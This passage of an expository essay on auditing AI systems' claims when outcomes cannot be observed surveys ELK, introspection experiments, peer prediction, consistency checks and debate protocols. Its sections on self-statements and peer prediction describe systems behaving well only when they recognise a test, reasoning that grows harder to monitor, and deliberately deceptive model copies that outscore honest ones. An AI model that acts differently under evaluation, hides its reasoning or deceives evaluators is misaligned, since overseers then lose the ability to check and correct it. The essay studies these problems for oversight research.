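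The replica diamonds show how a system's model could lack an answer to a question. Suppose a video predictor has learned only from footage and weight measurements, and has a single category for anything that looks and weighs like the diamond. If somebody asks whether the object in the vault is a real diamond, an honest reporter has nothing in the predictor's model to translate. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what honesty would mean for a variable with no counterpart in the system's model.

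### Answers that are true under a contrived interpretation

Even a reporter that faithfully translates the video predictor's internal state could mislead people, because the translation depends on a dictionary. The human labels are the only evidence about which dictionary is right, and a great many dictionaries are consistent with all the labels.

Suppose the video predictor's internal state consists of ten yes/no features, which allows 1,024 states, and people have labelled 600 of them. A dictionary for the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" specifies which states make the sentence true. It must agree with the 600 labels but can mark each of the other 424 states true or false, so $2^{424}$ dictionaries fit the labels.

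Most of these dictionaries are so complicated that a mild preference for simplicity would eliminate them. But one of the simplest defines "the diamond is in the vault" as "the camera will show a diamond." A reporter that used it would describe the video predictor's state accurately, but "diamond" would mean a picture of a diamond, so people would hear the same answers that a human simulator gives. The vaults with two imperfect instruments had a similar problem, because the calculation separated two kinds of vault without showing which kind held the diamonds.

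Even if a capable system understands what people mean by "diamond", that does not guarantee correct answers, because the intended dictionary could be available somewhere in the network without the reporter using it. The ELK report counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the system has this understanding, and a system that can predict how people discuss fake diamonds and hacked cameras meets that requirement.

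Training on correct labels can even penalise the intended dictionary. Suppose the video predictor is wrong about the diamond in 2% of the training situations. A reporter that uses the intended dictionary will repeat those mistakes and get 2% of the labels wrong. A contrived dictionary that happens to translate the mistaken states into correct answers has a lower training loss, so training can favour it over an honest account of what the predictor believes.

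## Can an AI's statements about itself be checked?

Suppose an AI system that screens loan applications rejects a woman's application and then makes five statements about itself. Checking each one would require a different kind of outcome.

| The system's statement | What could serve as the outcome |
|---|---|
| "I will refuse similar applications tomorrow." | What the system does tomorrow |
| "I would have refused a man with the same file." | What a copy does with the altered file |
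| "I refused because her income is too low." | How the answer changes with her income and other facts, and which parts of the system produce it |
| "I believe she would default." | The system's internal state, given a rule for what counts as a belief |
| "I feel sad about refusing her." | Nothing that everyone would accept |

### Running a copy

The claim about a man with the same file is counterfactual, like the claim about the patient who died after taking the drug. But here an auditor can get the missing outcome by loading a copy of the loan system, changing one word in the file and recording the answer.

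Chance complicates this, because language models usually choose each word at random from probabilities they compute. Suppose copies refuse the woman and the man each in half of all runs. Like the results of the drug trial, these rates don't show what would have happened in the particular run that refused her. But if the operator saved the random numbers from that run, the auditor can find out by using them again with the altered file. The auditor then has both the rule that produces the decision and the value of $u$, whereas nobody knew either for the patient.

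Copies can also supply as many outcomes as an auditor wants, and nobody has to wait for anything to happen in the world.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used such outcomes to test whether a language model has information about itself that outsiders don't. They asked questions such as what the second character of a model's reply to a given prompt would be, then ran that model on the prompt to check the answer. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Training GPT-4o on more examples raised its score only to about 35%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with scores of 49.4% and 36.6%.

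This self-knowledge was narrow. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they couldn't predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?"

Later studies disagree about how far the ability extends. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for how similar two models' predictions are, which Binder and colleagues had not done, and reached the negative result in its title. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that leading models do have privileged access to how they tend to respond, although the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. The dispute hardly matters for an audit of self-predictions,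 because the auditor can compare a prediction with the outcome whether the system introspected or guessed.

### What a copy can't show

Suppose a system leaks a password in 10% of real situations where someone asks for it cleverly, but never in a situation it recognises as a test. If it recognises 60% of the auditor's tests, the auditor will see leaks in only 4% of them. If it recognises every test, the auditor will see no leaks. Running more copies won't help, because the tests never include a situation the system treats as real.

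The UK's AI Security Institute found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

An exact replay gives a copy of the AI the same text and random numbers as the original, so nothing in the input can reveal the test, and the copy will do the same thing. But this only reproduces what is already on record. To learn anything new, the auditor has to change the input, and the change may reveal the test. Systems that act over many steps are even harder to test, because the auditor has to invent how people and websites would have responded to each new action.

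A statement can also change the behaviour it describes, as the bank forecasts did. Suppose a system must choose between two equally good routes, and 95% of the time it takes whichever one it has just named. If it names either route with 95% confidence, its forecast will be calibrated. Binder and colleagues avoided this effect by observing the behaviour in a separate conversation, but their method measures what a copy of the model does when it has made no forecast.

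Software is again easier to check than a bank, because an auditor can insert each possible statement into the conversation of a copy of the AI and count how often each outcome follows. Kim and Perdomo's version of OI requires a separate probability for each forecast, and the auditor can get these from the counts.

### Did the system give its real reason?

To check a loan system's statement that it refused an applicant because of low income, an auditor can raise the income in a copy of the file and see whether the decision changes. This test can mislead if the applicant also has an unpaid debt and either fact is enough for a refusal, because changing only one leaves the decision the same. The auditor can discover this by changing both, but these tests can't settle which of the two should be called the reason.

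Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish two properties we might want in an AI's statement about itself. The statement is *faithful* if it matches how the system actually decides, and *grounded* if the process it describes causes the statement. If a model says it is a neural network because its developers trained it to say so, the statement is accurate but isn't grounded in any self-inspection.

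Atkinson and colleagues trained a language model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights for five product attributes, so one might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and little about its price. The training examples showed the right choices but not the weights. The researchers then inferred the weights the model was using from its choices, and asked it in separate conversations to state them.

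| Stage of training | Correlation of weights used with the correct weights | Correlation of weights stated with weights used |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model already made good choices at the earlier stage but described them poorly. Its descriptions improved later without any training on self-description. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence of good explanations. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the weights the models used.

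Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by measuring how much each part of a model contributed to its choices and to its descriptions. Across 32 pairs of models, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This measure separates the groups without anyone reading the models' output. But the researchers knew what a correct description looked like because they had built each character's preferences out of five numbers, and few real decisions have such a simple structure.

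In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) also use choices between artificial profiles to ask whether a model's stated reasons reflect a systematic way of deciding or only imitate one.

### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the auditor can compare this text with the stated reason. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs that a system intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

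A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable proxy for the computation behind its answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out any steps, and are better at leaving out particular content when researchers tell them to. The tests don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use, and AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile.

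The auditor has good reason to investigate if the loan system's written reasoning mentions the applicant's sex, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that her sex played no part.

### Planting a concept in a model

Researchers can test some statements about internal states by creating the state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such experiments, which Anthropic ran on its Claude models in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activations when a prompt mentioned a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. To insert the concept, Lindsey added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey had told the model that this might happen, and asked it whether it detected an injected thought.

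A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept and had reported an injection before the planted word appeared in its answer. Otherwise, it might have detected the injection from what it was writing. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. The injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

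Most trials failed, however. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Even in successful trials, it often described how the injection felt, and Lindsey could not verify those details.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something is unusual, without recognising that anyone has altered its internal state. Lindsey's trials had either an injection or nothing unusual, so they couldn't separate these explanations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept. Four models with public weights often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases.

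Researchers have also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models or better. In one comparison, Gemma 3 27B got 48% right and the classifier got 57%, so success on the task doesn't require access to the model's internal state.

A general alarm that responds the same way to every concept can't explain every result. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a model from the Qwen family and measured how much information its responses carried about which concept had been injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes about 3.2 bits. The responses carried 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits after the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. That is far from reliable identification,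 but responses from a general alarm would carry no information about which concept was injected.

The same document raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9% and increased false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. Without it, the model usually denied any injection, although its internal activations showed clear signs of one. Training can also suppress such reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing unusual is happening inside it.

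The newest results suggest that some of these tasks are easier than they look. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked it which one. With the most favourable settings, the model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance leaves such an obvious trace that finding it doesn't show that a model can generally inspect its own reasoning. When the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer, the model's score fell to 37.7%.

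In all these experiments, the researchers know the right answer because they planted it. Applying the results to what a model says about its ordinary internal states assumes that these unchecked statements are true about as often as the checked ones.

### What counts as a belief?

The statement "I believe she would default" raises a different difficulty. An auditor with the system's code and parameters already has the facts that would make it true or false. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply directly, because a system with different beliefs would presumably contain different numbers, which the record would show.

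The auditor lacks a rule $B(w,c,s)$ that takes the system's parameters $w$, the conversation so far $c$ and a sentence $s$, and returns 1 if the system believes $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty also needs such a rule, because it compares an answer with the probabilities in the system's own model of the world.

With people, we can infer beliefs from bets, or pay for forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They suggest looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four criteria for when it is useful to call such a representation a belief:

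- *Accuracy.* On settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true.
- *Coherence.* It should give matching answers for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite answers for a sentence and its negation.
- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
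- *Use.* The model should rely on it when producing answers. If researchers alter the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry", the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

Accuracy isn't enough to show that a method detects truth, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method that read truth from a model's activations with more than 80% accuracy. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

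The criteria can be met to different degrees, and they include no rule for weighing one against another. Suppose a model has one representation that is 95% accurate but has little effect on its answers, and another that is 85% accurate and has a strong effect. If the two differ on whether the applicant would default, the auditor can measure both perfectly and still not know what the model believes.

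Use is the hardest criterion to test, because what a belief should make a system do depends on the system's aims. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a system whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them both benefit from true beliefs, but they behave very differently. Coherence is also hard to test fully. Fifty independent yes/no claims allow about a quadrillion combinations of answers, so an auditor can check only a small sample of them.

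More recent evidence is fairly favourable. Mendozza and Søgaard's *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied the four criteria and found strong accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, and reliable changes in behaviour when the representation was altered. Methods for reading the representation also worked across subjects when trained on varied data. The paper concludes that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories. Other theories may set different conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* surveys several accounts of what makes an internal state represent something.

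A system's aims are no easier to determine. If a system guarding a diamond in a vault leaves the door open, it may want to help a thief, or it may want to protect the diamond and believe that the door locks itself. More tests can rule out particular combinations of beliefs and aims, but Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. To choose among these sets, we need a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the system's position. We have to supply that standard ourselves because the system's parameters don't provide one.

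### Why reading the code isn't enough

Even code-access OI may not be the right test for such statements, because the outcomes in Dwork and colleagues' definition are events in the world rather than facts about the program.

To apply OI to a statement about belief, somebody has to choose a rule $B$ and use its output as the outcome. The auditor can then run the test, but the result depends on the rule. Suppose a developer proposes that a system believes whatever it says. Every unhedged statement of belief is then true by definition, so no distinguisher has any advantage, and even a system that constantly lies passes the test.

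### Claims about experience

There are no widely accepted criteria for checking an AI system's report that it feels sad. Functionalists hold that a system has experiences if its parts interact in the right way, whatever they are made of, but they disagree about which interactions matter. Others think that experience depends on living tissue, or on some physical property that digital computers lack. Illusionists deny that even people have private inner feelings of the kind they seem to have, and ask why a brain or a program would represent itself as having them. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can find out whether an AI system has experiences.

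A functionalist and someone who thinks experience requires a living body could agree on every measurement of the loan system and still disagree about whether it feels sad. Lindsey therefore leaves subjective experience aside and claims only that the models have some functional awareness of their internal states.

A system's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about feelings and its developers may have trained it to deny having any. Binder and colleagues presume that current answers to such questions are products of training, but hope that a model capable of introspection could one day tell us whether it is suffering. Even if a model were accurate on thousands of checkable statements about itself, we would have to assume that its accuracy extended to statements about its suffering.

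## Can agreement, consistency or argument stand in for the missing outcome?

An auditor who can't observe an outcome can still compare what several AI systems say about it, ask one system many related questions, or have two systems argue. These methods can be used today even for a claim about 2075, but none of them adds the outcome to the auditor's evidence. If the systems would say the same things whether the claim was true or false, the auditor needs an assumption that connects what they say to the truth.

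### Majority votes

A majority vote relies on systems making their mistakes independently. Suppose 15 models each answer 70% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. The majority is right about 95% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same errors.

Models trained on similar data share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the formula for correlated forecasts, ten such judges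 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Using better models may not help. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Agreement is better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between models to pick the best of 12 candidate answers, and this beat every other method that didn't use the correct answers. The paper estimates that shared errors are close to zero in competition mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ, but about 14% on a test with ten options per question. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so all the models that get it wrong give the same answer.

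### The Bayesian truth serum

Another problem with paying people to agree is that they can all give the answer they expect from everyone else. *Peer prediction* scores each person's report against other people's reports in a way meant to reward honesty. The best-known version is the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted.

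Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of people who gave answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean). Someone who answers $k$ and predicts a share $y_j$ for each possible answer $j$ scores

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\sum_j \bar{x}_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

The first term rewards the answer. The second is a proper scoring rule for the prediction, with a maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right.

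Suppose 40% of people answer "yes" to a question, but everyone predicted 25%. With natural logarithms, the first term is log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for a "yes" and log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for a "no". Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

Honest answers are rewarded because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is "yes" usually expects a higher share of "yes" answers than someone who believes "no" does. She therefore thinks the average prediction for "yes" is too low, so that answering "yes" will earn more. The argument assumes a large group whose members started with the same probabilities before seeing their own evidence, and it shows only that honesty is the best response if the others are honest too.

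Even when all this holds, the serum rewards honesty rather than truthfulness. Suppose the question is whether a bank is insolvent, and the 40% who say "yes" have heard a false rumour that they think few others have heard. Their honest but false answer scores 0.47. The formula uses only answers and predictions, so they would get the same score if the rumour were true.

The scores would also stay the same if everybody gave the opposite of their real answer and reversed their predictions to match. The two imperfect instruments in the vaults had the same ambiguity, because the readings fitted equally well with "present" and "absent" swapped.

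### Training models on one another's answers

Developers can use such scores to train a language model without knowing the right answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to believe. For each question, they sampled a group of answers from one model, each with a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer, and rewarded each answer according to its score. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results were as good as those from the same training with rewards for correct answers.

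Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the method targets the model's own belief. Accuracy presumably rose because the model usually had the right answer but had been dropping it when users objected. If the model had learned a misconception, nearly every answer in the group would contain it, and the training would make the model better at defending that misconception.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a different method, which compares several models. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. For example, if its answer raises the estimate from 30% to 90%, it scores log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10.

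The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training on the peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size. Using these scores also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) reports that having models score one another can improve factual accuracy without training.

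However, the method works much better on some subjects than on others. Across areas within a subject, the correlation between models' scores and their accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The choice of expert also matters. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the auditor still needs some recorded outcomes.

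They also told one, two or three of four copies of a model to deceive. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

Shared misconceptions can create such a majority even when no one intends to deceive. If two models have learned the same myth, one model's answer predicts the other's very well. The 1.10 in the example would be the same whether the shared answer was true or false.

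### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money by moving the forecast closer to the eventual outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last trader's forecast. Traders report one at a time, each after seeing all the earlier reports, and after every report the market closes with some fixed probability. If the last forecast is $r$, a trader who moved the forecast from $q_{t-1}$ to $q_t$ receives

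$$r\log\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}.$$

The usual market uses the same formula, but with the outcome, 1 or 0, in place of $r$. A trader who raises the forecast that the sea wall will last until 2075 from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses 0.26 if it closes at 30%. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the person whose forecast determines their pay.

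The last trader's report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because she has everyone else's information as well as her own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the traders are rational, start from the same probabilities, and have evidence that is independent once we know the true outcome.

That last condition, independence, matters most. Suppose ten traders each have a tip that is right 70% of the time, and all ten tips are that the wall will last. Starting from 50%, each independent tip multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the market closes at 99.98%. But if all ten traders got their tips from the same engineer's report, the chance that the wall will last is still only 70%. Traders who believe their tips are independent will still take the price to 99.98%, and the market will pay them for it.

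*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) doubts that such markets would work in practice, because nothing outside the market anchors the price. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected the replications to determine their pay, so this isn't evidence that a market works when traders know there will be no outcome.

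### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

An auditor can also look for contradictions within a single system's forecasts. Suppose an AI system gives the sea wall a 70% chance of lasting until 2075 and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of failing before then. If it treats these probabilities as fair prices, it should pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the wall lasts and 45 cents for one worth $1 if the wall fails. It then spends $1.15 and gets back $1 whether or not the wall lasts.

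The two true probabilities must add up to 100%, so the auditor knows decades before the outcome that at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind. Under the rule for conditional probabilities, a system that gives a 50% chance that the sea will rise by half a metre, and a 40% chance that the wall will fail if the sea does rise that much, must give a 20% chance that both will happen. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on opposites on more than half of the questions.

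Consistent forecasters also tended to be accurate. Across the models tested, the correlation between average inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. For the check on conditional probabilities, it was between 0.69 and 0.92. For the check on opposites, it was at least 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites but negative on questions drawn from news articles. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

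The relationship between consistency and accuracy weakened when researchers tried to use it. They built a forecaster that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but its consistency on other rules and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

The nearest consistent forecasts to 70% and 45% are 62.5% and 37.5%. This correction lowers the sum of the two squared errors by about 0.011 whether the wall lasts or fails. But if the wall lasts, the squared error on the original question rises from 0.09 to 0.14. We can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong, but not which forecast to change.

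In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to decide this by reading the reasoning behind each forecast. They compared it with other ways of correcting the same forecasts on new questions from ForecastBench.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of the rule that probabilities add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
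| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the methods removed every violation of that rule, yet one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their own model, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. They also trained on the real outcomes of past questions, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from consistency alone.

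Inconsistency can show that a forecaster is wrong, because no possible world has true probabilities that add up to 115%. But any consistent set of forecasts is correct in some possible world, and consistency checks don't show whether that world is ours. A system passes if it gives the wall a 70% chance of lasting and a 30% chance of failing, and it also passes if it reverses those numbers. A forecaster who says 50% to every question passes several of the checks, and a detailed conspiracy theory could pass them all.

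### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The assumption is that an honest debater can always expose a flaw in a false argument in a way the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a long program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a code library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

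Experimental results on debate are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and arranged for about half of these judges to start with a mistaken view of it (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Guessing would score 50%. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser didn't raise it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

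*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the variation. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

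### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater may be able to hide a flaw in an argument so that neither side can find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which they found in trials with human debaters and judges.

Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Assume for simplicity that only one range does. The honest debater knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one. If she challenges a range at random, she has a 90% chance of picking a true claim and losing.

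The dishonest debater could instead be required to write out the whole argument in steps a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long for even an AI system to produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error and loses if it is wrong.

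The estimator's probabilities can imply that exactly one of the claims about the ten ranges is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. The argument needs all ten claims to be true, so it fails on these probabilities. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and challenges the 90% as too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

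The estimator can't locate the factor, but the prover can't exploit this because it can't locate the factor either. In general, the estimator needs only probabilities that satisfy outcome indistinguishability with the prover as the distinguisher. The proof shows that the estimator can produce them with little more computation than the prover uses, as long as each step has only a few subclaims.

The cost is that the protocol also rejects some true arguments. If an argument has 1,000 essential steps and the estimator gives each a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it may still be certain that one of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, serious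 flaws in a sixth of all the studies wouldn't overturn the majority. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected this.)

The theorem treats the person's judgement in the last round as the ground truth. So debate can reduce a large claim to a small one, but someone must still be able to check the small one. In the software example, the judge can look up the library's version. A debate about last night's diamond might come down to whether the object on camera was a replica, which the judge would have no way to check.

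### Formal proof

A computer can check a mathematical claim that has a formal proof, which is a list of steps that each follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker verifies every step, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the system that wrote the proof, understand the argument or wait for any event. If the checker works correctly and accepts the proof, the claim follows from the axioms, and the auditor can record the claim's outcome as 1.

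The claim that 8,633 isn't prime has a short proof, 89 × 97 = 8,633, which anyone can check by multiplying, however hard the factors were to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly define the questions their protocol covers as those for which either answer, if correct, has a proof that a bounded computation can check. Unlike a proof checker, though, their computation may consult human judgement.

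A proof checker can confirm only the statement it is given. Engineers could prove that a sea wall will withstand every wave in a mathematical model of the coast, but the proof wouldn't show whether the model describes the sea correctly.

Even in mathematics, an auditor may lack many outcomes, because some conjectures are still neither proved nor disproved. The settled ones are probably easier, so a system's record on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest, as with other unchecked claims.

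## Can training on checkable questions, or reading the model's internals, fill the gap?

In most subjects, people know the answers to only some questions. A developer can train a language model on those questions and hope that it will also answer the rest correctly. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. Another approach, *unsupervised elicitation*, uses no known answers. Researchers assume that the model already distinguishes true statements from false ones internally, and they search for that distinction by looking for the structure they expect it to have.

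### From easy questions to hard ones

The SmartVault's developers relied on easy-to-hard generalization when they trained the reporter on situations that people could judge. The impossibility theorem doesn't show how often such training fails, so researchers test the method on hard questions whose answers they know but withhold from the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on simple factual statements also did well on harder multiple-choice questions.

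Developers can also try to influence how a model generalises by telling it how reliable its evaluator is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried this with one-digit sums. A model had to judge whether a user's answer was right. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing with the user. The evaluator's suggestibility, $s$, varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and each prompt described it. After training, the researchers described an evaluator with $s=0$, which the model had never encountered. The model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without the descriptions and 48.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. However, training did not overcome the model's original tendency to agree in three of the nine runs.

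This was a fairly easy case, because telling the truth already earned more reward whenever $s$ was below 1. In a second experiment, every training example had a political slant, which the prompt described. When the researchers then asked the model for unbiased answers, it was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0%, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop.

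For questions that nobody can judge, the model would have to interpret "an evaluator who cannot be fooled" as a request for the truth. It might instead take the phrase to mean a very careful person, like the ideal observer who checks the vault's camera for all 100 known flaws but misses the one that no human understands.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. It trains a probe on a model's activations in four steps:

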